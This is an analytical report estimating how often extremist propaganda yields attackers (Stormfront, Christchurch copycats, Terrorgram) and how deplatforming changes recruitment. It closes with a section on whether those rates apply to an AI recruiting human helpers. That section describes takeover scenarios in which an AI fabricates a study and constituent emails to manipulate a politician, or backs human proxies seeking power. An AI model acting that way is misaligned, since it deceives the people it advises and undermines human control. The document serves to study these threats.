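The evidence that the forum diverted people from violence is thin too. Stormfront banned threats and descriptions of illegal acts, and its members spent much of their time arguing. *Echo Chambers Exist! (But They're Full of Opposing Views)* (2020) counted 34,368 comments in 2012 in a section where opponents could debate members. But SPLC's *20 Years of Hate* reports that forums with looser rules were competing for Stormfront's users. If the people most interested in violence left for those forums, Stormfront's count would fall even if the forum had held no one back. Black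 himself blamed self-selection, writing in a post about Breivik, "We attract too many sociopaths," but he had an obvious interest in that explanation.

The six killers alone cannot show whether the forum raised or lowered its members' risk of killing. If membership doubled the risk, the forum caused three of the six to kill. If membership halved it, there would have been 12 killers without the forum. Determining the effect requires the rate of killing among equally committed white supremacists who never joined, which nobody has measured. The forum's month offline in 2017 is too short to replace that comparison, because only 0.1 killers would be expected in a month at the 2009–2014 rate.

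### Comparison with the Islamic State

Stormfront's rate of 21 killers per million accounts is close to the Islamic State's rate of 24.5 per million Americans who watched a whole beheading video. It is about four times the Islamic State's rate of 4.9 per million Americans who saw any of the footage. The first two rates are close partly by luck, because the Stormfront and Islamic State calculations count different kinds of exposure and different acts.

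Registering on a white-supremacist forum is a deliberate step, whereas many people saw the Islamic State's footage on the news. The Islamic State figure also includes failed attempts to travel, while Stormfront's includes only people who killed. In Hegghammer's data on jihadists, 12 of 106 plots led to deaths. If the same proportion held for Stormfront and each plot had one member, its three political killers would imply about 26 plotters, or 93 per million accounts.

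The comparison can also be limited to domestic attacks. The United States had 22 homegrown jihadist attacks from 2011 to 2017, or 0.36 per million of the 61 million adults who saw some of the footage. Stormfront's rate of 10 per million is almost 30 times as high, even though some of those 22 attacks killed nobody. Much of that gap probably exists because registered members are much more committed than casual viewers.

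Another difference is that more people will probably agree to travel to a war than to kill at home, but only while a territory exists and the borders stay open. People who went to Syria could expect companions and a role in a new state, and many never intended to fight. An attacker at home usually acts alone and can expect prison or death, and three of the six Stormfront killers shot themselves.

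White supremacists had no equivalent of the caliphate, although Black once tried to create one. In 1981 the authorities arrested him and nine other men as they prepared to sail to the Caribbean island of Dominica, overthrow its government and found a "white state". None of the ten would have appeared in a count of people who killed at home.

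## Counting copycat attacks from chan boards and Terrorgram

After the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019, at least six far-right attackers in four countries cited the killer in their writings or announcements. Few other cases link so many attackers to one piece of propaganda. It is much harder to estimate how many people saw that propaganda, or how many of these attackers would have acted anyway.

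### Image boards and Telegram channels

Anyone can post on an image board, or chan board, without registering. Unlike Stormfront, the boards therefore have no list of members to count.

In *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism*, Kupper, Christensen and colleagues (2022) describe how opinion on these boards changed. In 2015, when a white supremacist killed nine people at a Black church in Charleston, users still disagreed about whether mass killings helped or harmed their movement. By the time of the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting in October 2018, opposition to violence had weakened and praise for killers had become more common.

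Terrorgram, a network of Telegram group chats and channels, which broadcast to subscribers, began in 2019, a few months after Christchurch. ProPublica and the television series Frontline found that it started with seven accounts that advertised one another. A German research centre later tracked about 400 channels and 200 group chats. Users urged each other to commit terrorist attacks, which they hoped would make society collapse, and called people who had killed for the cause "saints". From 2021 a small inner group, the Terrorgram Collective, produced the network's longer publications.

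### The attacks and the evidence for influence

The table grades the evidence that earlier attackers or their online followers influenced each attack. "Explicit citation" means the attacker named or quoted an earlier one. "Shared forum" means he used a board or network that promoted such attacks. The weakest grade, "resemblance only", covers attackers who merely chose similar targets or expressed similar beliefs.

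| Attack | People killed | Evidence for influence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poway, US, April 2019 | 1 | Named the Christchurch killer 11 times and posted on the same board, 8chan | Explicit citation |
| El Paso, US, August 2019 | 23 | Endorsed the Christchurch killer's text and posted on 8chan | Explicit citation |
| Bærum, Norway, August 2019 | 1 | Told investigators that Christchurch had inspired him | Explicit citation |
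| Halle, Germany, October 2019 | 2 | Thanked the Christchurch killer in unpublished notes | Explicit citation |
| Eslöv, Sweden, August 2021 | 0 | Quoted the Christchurch killer and left a letter honouring him | Explicit citation |
| Buffalo, US, May 2022 | 10 | Copied whole pages of the Christchurch killer's text | Explicit citation |
| Bratislava, Slovakia, October 2022 | 2 | Talked with Terrorgram leaders over three years | Shared forum, with direct contact |
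| Aracruz, Brazil, late 2022 | 4 | Allegedly in contact with a Terrorgram leader | Shared forum, with alleged contact |
| Eskişehir, Turkey, August 2024 | None reported | US officials say Terrorgram inspired or guided him | Shared forum |
| San Diego, US, May 2026 | 3 | Writings reportedly took Christchurch as their main model | Explicit citation, not confirmed by investigators |

The San Diego attack is a provisional entry. Two teenagers killed three men at the Islamic Center there and then killed themselves. *The teens who attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that they left a document as long as the Christchurch killer's and gave themselves a name that refers to him. But *Police seize over 30 guns, crossbow from homes* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that the FBI was still analysing the writings two days after the attack, and that the authorities would not say what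 the pair believed. The calculations below therefore exclude San Diego unless otherwise noted.

The number of people involved in San Diego is also unsettled. Prosecutors accuse a 17-year-old girl of livestreaming the attack and circulating the attackers' writings (Miller, *Teen who livestreamed California mosque shooting charged with murder*, 2026). Her lawyer says prosecutors have not given him enough information to defend her (Associated Press, *Lawyer says prosecutors haven't offered details of teen's alleged ties*, 2026). San Diego would add one to a count of attacks, two to a count of attackers and, if a court convicts her, three to a count of operatives.

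None of the ten attacks falls in the weakest grade, but a shooting in Jacksonville, Florida, would. A white man killed three Black people at a shop and left racist writings. ProPublica reports that a Terrorgram leader then turned those writings into an audiobook. The audiobook shows that the network used his attack as propaganda, but not that it had influenced him.

Even an explicit citation proves only exposure and admiration. A man who wants fame among people who revere the Christchurch killer has a reason to mention him, whether or not the killer's words affected his decision. The evidence from Bærum is stronger because it includes timing: the attacker had watched the Christchurch video, but reportedly decided to act only after he read the killer's text, eight days before his own attack. The Buffalo attacker first planned to strike on the anniversary of Christchurch, which suggests that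 the earlier attack influenced his timing. Neither case shows what the man would have done if Christchurch had never happened.

### What the attackers copied

Kupper and colleagues compared the language of ten far-right attackers from 2011 to 2022. They searched the attackers' long texts, online announcements, livestreams and writing on their equipment for names, phrases and structures that one attacker had taken from another.

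The copying is easiest to measure in the self-interviews that five of the ten wrote, in which the attacker answers his own questions. The Christchurch killer used 87 questions. The Poway attacker used 20, two of them identical to Christchurch questions and 13 similar. The Halle attacker used 23, of which 17 resembled questions earlier attackers had asked. The Buffalo attacker used 67, of which 49 (73 per cent) matched the Christchurch text exactly. Kupper and colleagues also cite the Anti-Defamation League's finding that 23 per cent of the whole Buffalo text matched the Christchurch text word for word.

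Long matches like these are better evidence of exposure than a survey answer because they can hardly arise by chance. Short matches are less convincing. For example, the only two questions that the Poway attacker shared exactly with the Christchurch killer were about mainstream American politics, and he could have thought of them himself.

The study cannot show how often exposure leads to violence. All six later attackers in it cited Christchurch, but the researchers needed cases with texts or recordings to analyse, so other far-right attackers may not have done so. They also had no comparison group of board users who repeated the same phrases but never hurt anyone.

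Seven of the ten attackers announced their attacks in posts or messages that the researchers could compare. Six of these asked others to spread their material, and three of the seven encouraged readers to carry out their own attacks. The six were therefore trying to enlarge the audience from which later attackers might come.

### Views of the Christchurch video

Kupper and colleagues call for research on the "eyeball-to-violence ratio", which compares the number of people who have seen terrorist images or texts with the number who then used violence. This is the inverse of the raw yield. They took the phrase from *Online Counter-Terrorism*, a 2022 talk by Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The Reviewer also mentioned an unresolved debate over whether online radicalisation is contagious or affects only people already susceptible.

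Facebook published some of the numbers needed for the denominator. In *Update on New Zealand*, Sonderby (2019), then the company's deputy general counsel, reported that the video had fewer than 200 views during the live broadcast and about 4,000 in total before Facebook removed it. In the first 24 hours the company removed about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* points out that Facebook removed the other 300,000 or so only after users had posted them.

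Most of the Facebook audience probably watched one of those 300,000 copies, but Sonderby gave no view count for them. As a rough guide, the Islamic State videos that YouTube removed within two hours in 2018 averaged 14 views each. The copies would have had 4.2 million views at that rate, or 30 million at 100 views each.

| Denominator | Number | Six attackers, per million | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
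| Live views | Under 200 | Over 30,000 | No evidence that any of the six watched live |
| Views of the original before removal | 4,000 | 1,500 | Leaves out everyone who watched a copy |
| Uploads that Facebook blocked | 1.2 million | 5 | Nobody saw these on Facebook |
| Posted copies, at 14 views each | 4.2 million | 1.4 | The number of views per copy is a guess |
| Posted copies, at 100 views each | 30 million | 0.2 | The number of views per copy is a guess |

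Only the last two rows come close to a raw yield. The blocked uploads show that many people already had the file, but one person could have tried to upload it dozens of times.

The small number of attackers adds further uncertainty. As with Stormfront's six killers, the expected number could be anywhere from 2.2 to 13.1, so even if the audience were exactly 4.2 million, the yield of 1.4 per million could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 3.1.

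A count of one day's views on Facebook also leaves out views on other sites and in later years. The Buffalo attacker, for example, said he had become serious only in 2022. Outside counts of copies do little to help estimate these missing views. ProPublica cites researchers who found more than 12,000 copies online in the first 24 hours, only 4% of the number that Facebook removed from its own site after they were posted. The researchers must have missed most copies or counted them differently.

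The video may also be the wrong exposure to measure, since the Bærum attacker decided to act after reading the text. Nobody has counted the text's readers, but if there were a tenth as many as the video's 4.2 million viewers, the yield per reader would be ten times as high, or 14 per million.

A yield for the boards themselves is even harder to calculate, because the number of posts doesn't show the number of readers. The Poway attacker, for example, said he had spent a year and a half on 8chan mostly reading.

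### How many crimes to attribute to Terrorgram

Published counts for Terrorgram range from three cases to 35, because journalists and officials used different tests for a link.

ProPublica and Frontline identified 35 crimes linked to Terrorgram. In each, the offender had posted in a Terrorgram chat, followed a Terrorgram account, or belonged to an organised group whose leaders took part in the network. A month later, *White supremacist Terrorgram network allegedly inspired teen accused of killing parents* (Thompson and Bandler, 2025) gave the total as around three dozen criminal cases, including at least three mass shootings.

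The official lists are shorter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leaders of Transnational Terrorist Group Charged with Soliciting Hate Crimes*, which announced the indictment of Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison in September 2024, listed three people whom Terrorgram's leaders had allegedly "inspired or guided": the Bratislava and Eskişehir attackers and a man who planned an attack on energy facilities in New Jersey. The U.S. Department of State's *Terrorist Designations of The Terrorgram Collective and Three Leaders*, which announced the group's designation in January 2025, gave the same three examples and described them as "motivated and facilitated by the group".

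Humber later pleaded guilty to all the charges against her, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Pleads Guilty to Soliciting Hate Crimes*. By her sentencing in December 2025, the official list had grown to seven. The department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* added the Aracruz shooting, plots in Tennessee and Wisconsin, and an attempt to assassinate an Australian official.

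| Count | Test for a link | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica and Frontline, March 2025 | The offender took part in the network, followed it, or belonged to a group whose leaders took part | 35 crimes |
| Justice Department indictment, September 2024 | Terrorgram's leaders allegedly inspired or guided the offender | 3 named |
| State Department designation, January 2025 | The group motivated and facilitated the attack or attempt | The same 3 named |
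| Justice Department at sentencing, December 2025 | Humber and the Collective inspired and guided the offender | 7 named |

The journalists' test measures contact with the network, so their total resembles the numerator of a raw yield. But the total may include people who never saw Terrorgram material, because a person qualifies if their group's leader participated. ProPublica describes one such case, a Missouri man who planned to bomb a hospital and whose neo-Nazi organisation recruited in a Terrorgram chat. The total also includes crimes far less serious than an attack, such as death threats against a journalist.

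The officials word their claim about influence more strongly, but they list examples rather than totals. The designation did not require a count. The legal standard quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Specially Designated Global Terrorist Designations of The Terrorgram Collective* required only that the group had committed or attempted terrorism, posed a significant risk of committing it, or had trained for it. Humber's guilty plea establishes that she urged people to commit crimes, but not how many of them would otherwise have done nothing.

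The size of the audience is also uncertain. One of the most popular channels had nearly 5,000 subscribers, so about 5,000 people is a reasonable minimum. Adding up the subscribers of all 400 channels would count many people more than once. Using an invented figure of 50,000 people reached over the network's lifetime, the 35 crimes would give a raw yield of 700 per million, assuming one offender per crime. The seven official cases would give 140 per million. With an audience of 5,000, both rates would be ten times as high.

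Counting only the killers in Bratislava and Aracruz gives Terrorgram a rate of 40 killers per million with the larger audience and 400 with the smaller. Stormfront's rate was 21 per million registered accounts. Terrorgram's may be higher partly because people who sought out a network devoted to terrorism were already closer to violence than the average Stormfront member.

Personal attention is another possible reason. The Bratislava attacker joined the chats at 16, and three leading members urged him to act over the next three years. One of them told investigators about exchanging only one brief message with him, but chat logs that ProPublica obtained show many conversations between them. Without the logs, the attacker might have seemed only to have read propaganda. Terrorgram's yield therefore reflects both broadcasting and one-to-one coaching, and probably overstates the yield of broadcasting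 alone.

### If each attack prompts others

Yields are calculated as if the amount of propaganda were fixed, but each copycat attack adds to it. The formula for recruits who persuade their friends also applies here. If each attack prompts R others on average, and R is below 1, the average total, including the first attack, is 1 / (1 − R). If R is 0.5, the first attack prompts half an attack on average, that half prompts a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. Counting only the first attack would then underestimate the total by half. If R is 0.9, the total is ten.

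The estimate of R is the number of attacks prompted by an earlier attack, divided by the total number of attacks. Christchurch and the six attacks that cited it make seven, so R would be 6/7, or 0.86. Chance alone makes this estimate very imprecise. If the expected number of follow-on attacks was between 2.2 and 13.1, R is between 0.31 and 1.9. At 0.31, one attack leads to a total of 1.5, counting the first. Above 1, the formula for this total no longer applies, because the expected number of attacks grows without limit.

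The larger problem is deciding which attacks an earlier one prompted. If S of the N attacks would have happened without an earlier one, R is (N − S)/N, and the formula reduces to N/S. If Christchurch is the only starting attack, S is 1 and the formula returns the number of attacks on the list, so the estimate of 0.86 adds nothing to the original count of seven.

| Assumption | Follow-on attacks | All attacks | R | Total per starting attack |
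|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch prompted all six that cited it, directly or indirectly | 6 | 7 | 0.86 | 7 |
| Half of the six would have happened anyway | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 1.75 |
| San Diego also belongs to the chain | 7 | 8 | 0.88 | 8 |
| San Diego, Bratislava, Aracruz and Eskişehir all belong | 10 | 11 | 0.91 | 11 |
| The six, plus 43 unrelated attacks (invented number) | 6 | 50 | 0.12 | 1.14 |

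The last row matters because a study of copycats starts with attacks that have visible links to other attacks. A fair estimate of R must also include far-right attacks that cited nobody and inspired nobody. It must include foiled plots too, because otherwise R would partly measure how often police stop attacks.

The timing of attacks does not establish whether one led to another either. Kupper and colleagues distinguish contagion, a rise in attacks over the weeks after a widely publicised one, from copycat attacks, which can follow months or years later. Five of the ten attacks they studied took place between March and October 2019, and the next came 22 months later. The 2019 cluster could be contagion, or the same boards and political events could have influenced all five attackers separately. The long delays also mean that we can never be certain a chain of attacks has ended. If the reports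 about San Diego are right, Christchurch was still inspiring attackers after seven years.

The formula also assumes that every attack is equally likely to prompt others. All six attackers cited Christchurch, but far fewer cited the attacks in between. Suppose Christchurch prompted all six and the other attacks prompted none. R would still average 0.86, but another attack like Christchurch would lead to six more and one like Poway to none. The real difference is probably smaller, since the Bærum attacker also named the Poway and El Paso attackers, and the Eslöv attacker copied words from the Halle livestream.

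School shootings show a similar imbalance. Kupper and colleagues cite a count of more than 100 people who, over 20 years, carried out or planned imitations of the 1999 Columbine High School massacre. Katherine Keneally of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, told WTOP News that people in violent online communities want to emulate the deadliest attacks. An average R would therefore overestimate the effect of most attacks and badly underestimate the effect of the few most notorious ones.

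## Using account removals to test whether volume matters

Multiplying a yield by the size of an audience assumes that recruits rise and fall in proportion to exposure. Account removals offer a way to test this. When a company shuts down a movement's accounts, which researchers call deplatforming, exposure drops suddenly. If the yield per exposure is stable, the number of recruits should drop by the same proportion. The elasticity measures how closely the two move together:

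elasticity = ln(A₂/A₁) / ln(E₂/E₁)

A₁ and E₁ are the number of recruits and the amount of exposure before the removal, and A₂ and E₂ are the same quantities afterwards. An elasticity of 1 means recruits fell in proportion to exposure, and 0 means they did not fall at all. If exposure falls to a fifth of its earlier level and recruits fall to half, the elasticity is ln 0.5 / ln 0.2, or about 0.43.

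In that example, the yield per exposure has risen to 2.5 times its old level. One possible reason is that people had been seeing far more propaganda than it took to persuade them. Another is self-selection, in which viewers already inclined to act followed the movement to its new accounts and most of those it lost would never have acted.

Small counts make the elasticity estimate imprecise. If the number of recruits fell from 40 to 20 while exposure fell to a fifth, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.76, and clustering would widen it.

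### The Islamic State on Twitter

Twitter began suspending large numbers of the Islamic State's supporters in September 2014, just as Berger and Morgan started collecting data. By January 2015 it had suspended 678 of the 20,000 accounts in their main sample, or 3.4 per cent. The suspended accounts had twice as many followers as the rest and received nine times as many retweets, so they had attracted about a quarter of the sample's retweets.

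Supporters responded by opening nearly 3,500 new accounts in September, but the pace then dropped steeply. By February, those who remained were putting more than three times as much effort as before into promoting replacement accounts.

Different measures of exposure fell by different amounts. The next table uses three from Berger and Morgan's data, along with an illustrative assumption that the number of recruits halved over the same months.

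| Measure of exposure | Autumn 2014 | Early 2015 | Elasticity if recruits halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily tweets with the group's main hashtag | 40,000 or more | Under 5,000 | 0.33 |
| Supporters' accounts, lowest estimate | 46,000 | 30,000 | 1.6 |
| Followers, counted once for each account they followed | 33 million | 42 million | −2.9 |

The follower totals are the number of accounts multiplied by their average number of followers, excluding accounts with more than 20,000 followers. They are rough because the two samples are not perfectly comparable. The total rose even though the number of accounts fell, because the average nearly doubled, from 725 to 1,408. Berger and Morgan also found that supporters were increasingly following one another, so many of the extra followers may have already been in the movement. Use of the hashtag is a better measure of how many outsiders saw the material,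 although the group's opponents posted many of the tweets that still used it in February.

Twitter then suspended far more accounts. Fortune (2016) reported the company's claim that it had closed 360,000 terrorist-related accounts in about a year. *Disrupting Daesh* (Conway, Khawaja and colleagues, 2018) gives the company's total from August 2015 to the end of 2017 as 1,210,357. That is 26 times the lowest estimate of the group's supporter accounts in 2014, which suggests that many suspensions were of people Twitter had already suspended. The total also overstates the cut in exposure, because in the first half of 2017 Twitter closed three quarters of the accounts before they had tweeted.

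Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, tracked a list of English-speaking Islamic State supporters from June to October 2015. Between 25 August and 21 September, Twitter suspended an average of about 1.8 per cent of the list each day. At that rate, the list would have lost about 42 per cent of its accounts in a month without replacements, but returning users kept the network roughly the same size. Berger and Perez found that the four users who had come back most often rarely regained their earlier follower counts, even when Twitter left them alone for several days. Four users are a small sample, but the finding shows why counting accounts can miss a loss of reach.

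By 2017 the network had shrunk. Between February and early April, Conway and colleagues looked for every account that openly supported the Islamic State and had at least one follower, and found 722. Twitter suspended about 65 per cent of them within 70 days of their creation. The median account had 14 followers, compared with 177 in 2014. George Washington University's Program on Extremism found that most of the 1,782 English-language accounts it studied in 2016 and 2017 lasted less than 50 days, but warned against overstating how much the suspensions had hurt the group online.

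Supporters adapted by using accounts they expected to lose. On 3 April 2017, Conway and colleagues found 153 accounts linking to that day's official propaganda. Supporters seemed to have created 50 of them that evening for the purpose. Only 35 per cent of the 153 were still active at the end of the next day, but by then supporters had opened a similar number to distribute the next batch. People who knew where to look could therefore still find the propaganda, but casual users were much less likely to come across it.

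### Telegram in November 2019

Many supporters had moved to Telegram. In November 2019, Europol, the EU's police agency, worked with the company to remove them. Eurojust's *EU judicial and law enforcement authorities join forces to disrupt terrorist propaganda* (2019) reports that the wider operation involved 12 EU countries and nine online companies and flagged more than 26,000 items for removal. CyberScoop reports that Telegram removed over 5,000 accounts and bots in two days, compared with a typical 200 to 300.

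The number of accounts removed is a poor guide to the effect of removing them. According to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*, Telegram had disabled more accounts on one day in December 2018 than on 22 November 2019, yet the later action seemed to do far more damage. It hit the Nashir News Agency, which distributed Islamic State's official propaganda. Hundreds of the agency's channels disappeared, and they had yet to recover when CTC published an interview with a Europol official about the operation.

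The most detailed evidence comes from CREST's *How Telegram disruption impacts jihadist platform migration*, which analysed 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. Europol's October 2018 action had a modest effect, whereas its 2019 action caused a large and lasting drop in posts. Supporters created 12 new channels after the 2018 action, and these lasted an average of 302 days. After the 2019 action they created 105, but these lasted an average of only 14 days because the removals continued.

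The short-lived channels averaged 57 posts a day, while the others averaged fewer than five. Multiplying these averages suggests that the 105 short-lived channels published about 83,000 posts in total, five times as many as the 12 others. But two weeks is little time to gather subscribers, so the short-lived channels' posts may have reached fewer people.

Views seem to have fallen less than one would expect from the removals. GNET (2020) reports 37,000 views for an Islamic State video released just before the operation and more than 21,000 for one released in January 2020, a drop of at most 43 per cent. Two videos on different subjects cannot establish a trend, and the second was still gaining views. Supporters were also trying other services, such as TamTam and Hoop Messenger, and Telegram's counter would not include views there.

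Later removals followed a similar pattern. RSIS's *Key Trends in Digital Extremism 2025* reports that the Islamic State lost its two main archive websites in mid-2024 and new ones had replaced them by early 2025.

### Why the fall in travel does not settle the question

Travel to Syria and Iraq fell over the same years as the group's presence on Twitter, and the two look closely linked in a simple calculation. Arrivals fell 40-fold, from 2,000 a month in 2014 to 50 a month in 2016, according to figures Cook and Vale cite. Supporters' accounts fell about 64-fold, from at least 46,000 in late 2014 to 722 in early 2017. Taken at face value, these figures give an elasticity of arrivals with respect to accounts of 0.89, which is close to proportional. If average followers per account also fell as much as the median did, the elasticity would be 0.55.

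The dates do not match exactly, and the calculation leaves out Telegram. Counting the audience there would make the fall in exposure smaller and the elasticity higher. The bigger problem is that many other things made travel harder or less attractive at the same time.

| Period | Other changes affecting travel | Account removals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to early 2015 | The UN Security Council required states to criminalise travel to join terrorist groups. France introduced travel bans, and Britain allowed police to seize passports at the border. | Twitter's first large wave |
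| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | Kurdish forces captured the border town of Tal Abyad from the Islamic State. Turkey increased arrests and border patrols. | 15,000 to 18,000 a month on Twitter |
| 2016 | The group lost Fallujah in June, Manbij in August and its last stretch of the Turkish border in September. | About 40,000 a month on Twitter from February to July |
| 2017 | The group lost Mosul in July and Raqqa in October. | About 50,000 a month on Twitter in the first half of the year |
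| 2019 | The group lost its last territory in Syria in March. | The Telegram operation in November |

The elasticity for accounts depends almost entirely on how much of the 40-fold fall in arrivals an analyst attributes to these other changes. If they had no effect, the elasticity is 0.89. If they would have halved arrivals by themselves, it is 0.72. If they would have cut arrivals 20-fold, the removals explain only a further halving, and the elasticity is 0.17. If they explain the entire fall, it is zero. An analyst cannot tell from the travel figures which of these is right.

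Losing territory also reduced exposure directly. Berger and Perez noted that fewer users were posting from Syria and Iraq, partly because some prominent ones had died. A military defeat could therefore reduce both propaganda and recruitment even if neither affected the other.

Twitter's uneven enforcement suggests a better comparison. A later study by the same team as *Disrupting Daesh* found that Twitter suspended 94 per cent of accounts supporting the Islamic State but only 23 per cent of those supporting Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, a rival jihadist group in Syria. These figures come from a description of the study in a submission to REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. Foreign recruits to both groups faced many of the same border controls and travel bans, so if removals mattered, recruitment to the Islamic State should have fallen faster than recruitment to Hay'at Tahrir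 al-Sham. The comparison would still have to allow for the two groups' different fortunes in the war.

The Telegram operation avoids some of the problems with the Twitter data because it was sudden and CREST measured activity before and after it. But it came eight months after the group lost its last territory, when there was little travel left to measure. National authorities also took enforcement action offline as part of the operation, so a fall in attacks afterwards could have come from police work.

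### Far-right audiences after removals

The strongest evidence on how removals affect an audience comes from Facebook. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six occasions when the company removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Both researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and had daily records of what 26,359 people in the organisations' audiences saw and posted.

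The six removals happened on different dates, so Thomas and Wahedi could compare an audience that had just lost its organisation with audiences that had not yet lost theirs. The dates depended on when investigators finished gathering evidence, not on how the audience was behaving. Comparing them this way also removes the effect of events that affected all the groups, such as the George Floyd protests, which began during the study and caused a jump in hateful content.

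On average, people saw nearly half a piece less hateful content a day, about 10 per cent below the average of 4.9 pieces. They also saw less hateful content from sources other than the removed members, so they were not simply replacing it on Facebook. People who had rarely or never viewed the organisation's posts saw and produced less hate, while those who had viewed the most saw and produced more at first, then fell below their earlier level within about two months.

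These results cover only Facebook, so anyone who moved to similar material elsewhere would look like a success. Research on Parler, a social network popular with the American right, shows how large this error can be. Apple, Google and Amazon stopped hosting Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023) measured what people viewed across several fringe sites, because counting posts and comments tends to underestimate activity after a shutdown. Parler's users became more active on other fringe sites, and their total activity on such sites did not fall significantly. Data from Parler alone would have shown a near-total loss of exposure when there was little or none.

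Banned users can also be loyal to their new site. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, found that people banned from Twitter were more likely to stay active on Gettr, a smaller rival, than people who used both sites. Mitts argues in her book *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025) that differences in platforms' rules let extremist groups keep organising where enforcement is weaker.

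Removing a group's leaders may also leave its followers' ties intact. In *Subdued but Unbroken*, Zhong and Zhang analysed 12 million tweets from about 9,000 followers of the Proud Boys, a far-right group whose accounts Twitter removed in August 2018. The removal did little to weaken the followers' cohesion and may have led them to seek contacts outside the group.

The clearest split between casual and committed users was on Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organising harassment. When internet companies tried to force it offline in 2022, about 87 per cent of casual users left but half of the core members stayed, according to HackerNoon's *How hard is it to deplatform online hate communities*. Newcomers replaced some of those who left, so the number of active users fell by only about half.

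This split can produce a low elasticity even if the forum persuades nobody. Suppose a forum has 9,000 casual users and 1,000 core members, loses users at the Kiwi Farms rates, and gains no new ones. Its audience falls from 10,000 to 1,670. If only core members ever act, and those who leave give up the cause, the number likely to act falls by half and the elasticity is 0.39. If the core members who leave remain just as likely to act, the elasticity is zero.

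However, that calculation covers only the short term. Some casual users would have become core members later, and Thomas and Wahedi argue that an organisation is most likely to influence the people on its edge. Removing the casual audience could therefore barely change recruitment in the first few months but reduce it several years later.

### Why almost no study counts attacks

None of the removal studies described here counts people who travelled or attacked, mainly because attacks are too rare. The Facebook removals cut exposure to hateful content by about 10 per cent. If the number of attackers fell in proportion, a study would need about 730 attackers before the removal and 660 afterwards to have even a 50 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. By comparison, Stormfront had 286,000 accounts and at most six killers in five years.

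A deeper cut in exposure would be much easier to study. If exposure fell to a fifth of its earlier level and attackers fell from ten to two, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the cut would have to include the sites people moved to, and nobody could attribute the fall in attackers to the removal if the police had arrested many of the group's members in the same month.

Researchers would also have to link social media companies' records of which accounts saw the material to police and court records of who committed the crimes. That means identifying the people behind pseudonyms, and Thomas and Wahedi's records had no names attached. Violence can also come long after exposure. Their longest analysis covered 73 days, but several of the attackers who cited Christchurch acted years afterwards. The German study of Facebook outages did measure attacks, but an outage ends too soon to show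 what a permanent loss of audience would do.

The removals show that companies can greatly reduce a movement's casual audience on one platform, but that its most committed followers are harder to dislodge. Since committed followers are also more likely to act, recruitment probably falls by a smaller percentage than exposure in the short term. This would mean an elasticity below 1, but the evidence is too weak to give a figure.

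This uncertainty matters most when an analyst applies a yield to a much larger audience. If ten times as many Americans had seen the beheading footage, the number who left or tried to leave for Syria or Iraq would have risen from 300 to 3,000 at an elasticity of 1, but only to about 800 at an elasticity of 0.43.

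## Deciding whether extremist yields apply to recruitment by AI

The yields for the Islamic State and the online far right describe people who knew which cause they were serving and accepted the risks. An AI system that needed human help might not need people like that, because it could pay people or mislead them about whom the work was for. Extremist recruitment provides no useful estimate of how often either approach would work.

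### Three kinds of helper

A knowing helper knows that the work is for an AI and does it out of conviction or attachment. A paid helper works for money and may not care who the client is. A deceived helper believes the work is for someone else, such as an employer.

| Helper | Example | What the AI has to achieve | Better source for a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | An engineer breaks the law to stop a company from shutting a model down | The person comes to share the AI's aim and accepts the risk | Extremist recruitment |
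| Paid | A contractor rents servers for an anonymous client | The fee outweighs the trouble and the risk | How often people accept similar paid work |
| Deceived | An official dismisses an adviser because of false evidence | The person does not notice that anything is wrong | Fraud, impersonation and bad advice from trusted sources |

Extremist yields are tiny largely because so few people will take on a dangerous cause. The contractor and the official can help an AI without taking one on. A low extremist yield therefore suggests that committed helpers would be rare, but not that an AI would have trouble finding help.

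Some cases combine knowing recruitment with deception. ICCT suggests that AI could help recruit people for terror plots by automating conversations with targets on social media. Someone recruited this way would knowingly join the movement but be wrong about who had recruited him. Extremist yields would apply to his decision to join, but he would be a deceived helper if the AI were using the movement for its own ends. Blackmail is a different case because the victim knows what he is doing but has not been won over.

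### What three takeover arguments require

Three online essays argue that an AI could gain power by influencing people, and each relies on a different mix of helpers.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it is a mistake to picture persuasion as a salesman working on a customer. In the essay's main example, a politician has come to depend on an AI's advice. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then tells him that a long-serving adviser is undermining him. A think-tank study and many emails from constituents seem to support the claim, but the AI has fabricated the study and some of the emails. The politician has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the AI's earlier claims that were surprising but true.

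He would be a deceived helper, so no extremist yield applies to him. One commenter objected that human technical advisers already hold this kind of position. Many exaggerate the threats in their field, and politicians sometimes trust them too much, but democracies have survived. The author replied that human advisers reach few decision-makers, who still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI could advise many decision-makers at once and also summarise the documents they would need to check its advice. The commenter agreed that leaders would be tempted to defer to an AI that capable, but would not call this "persuasion".

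In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the AI backs a "portfolio of human proxies" who seek political power, then concentrates on those who make progress. This plan needs a few very capable people before it needs a mass following. A friend of the author objected that societies notice strange events and push back, and the author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte had all overcome such resistance. But these examples were chosen because they succeeded, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed, just as Lisleby's recruitment rate can't be used to estimate Norway's. The author accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, but doesn't estimate how many.

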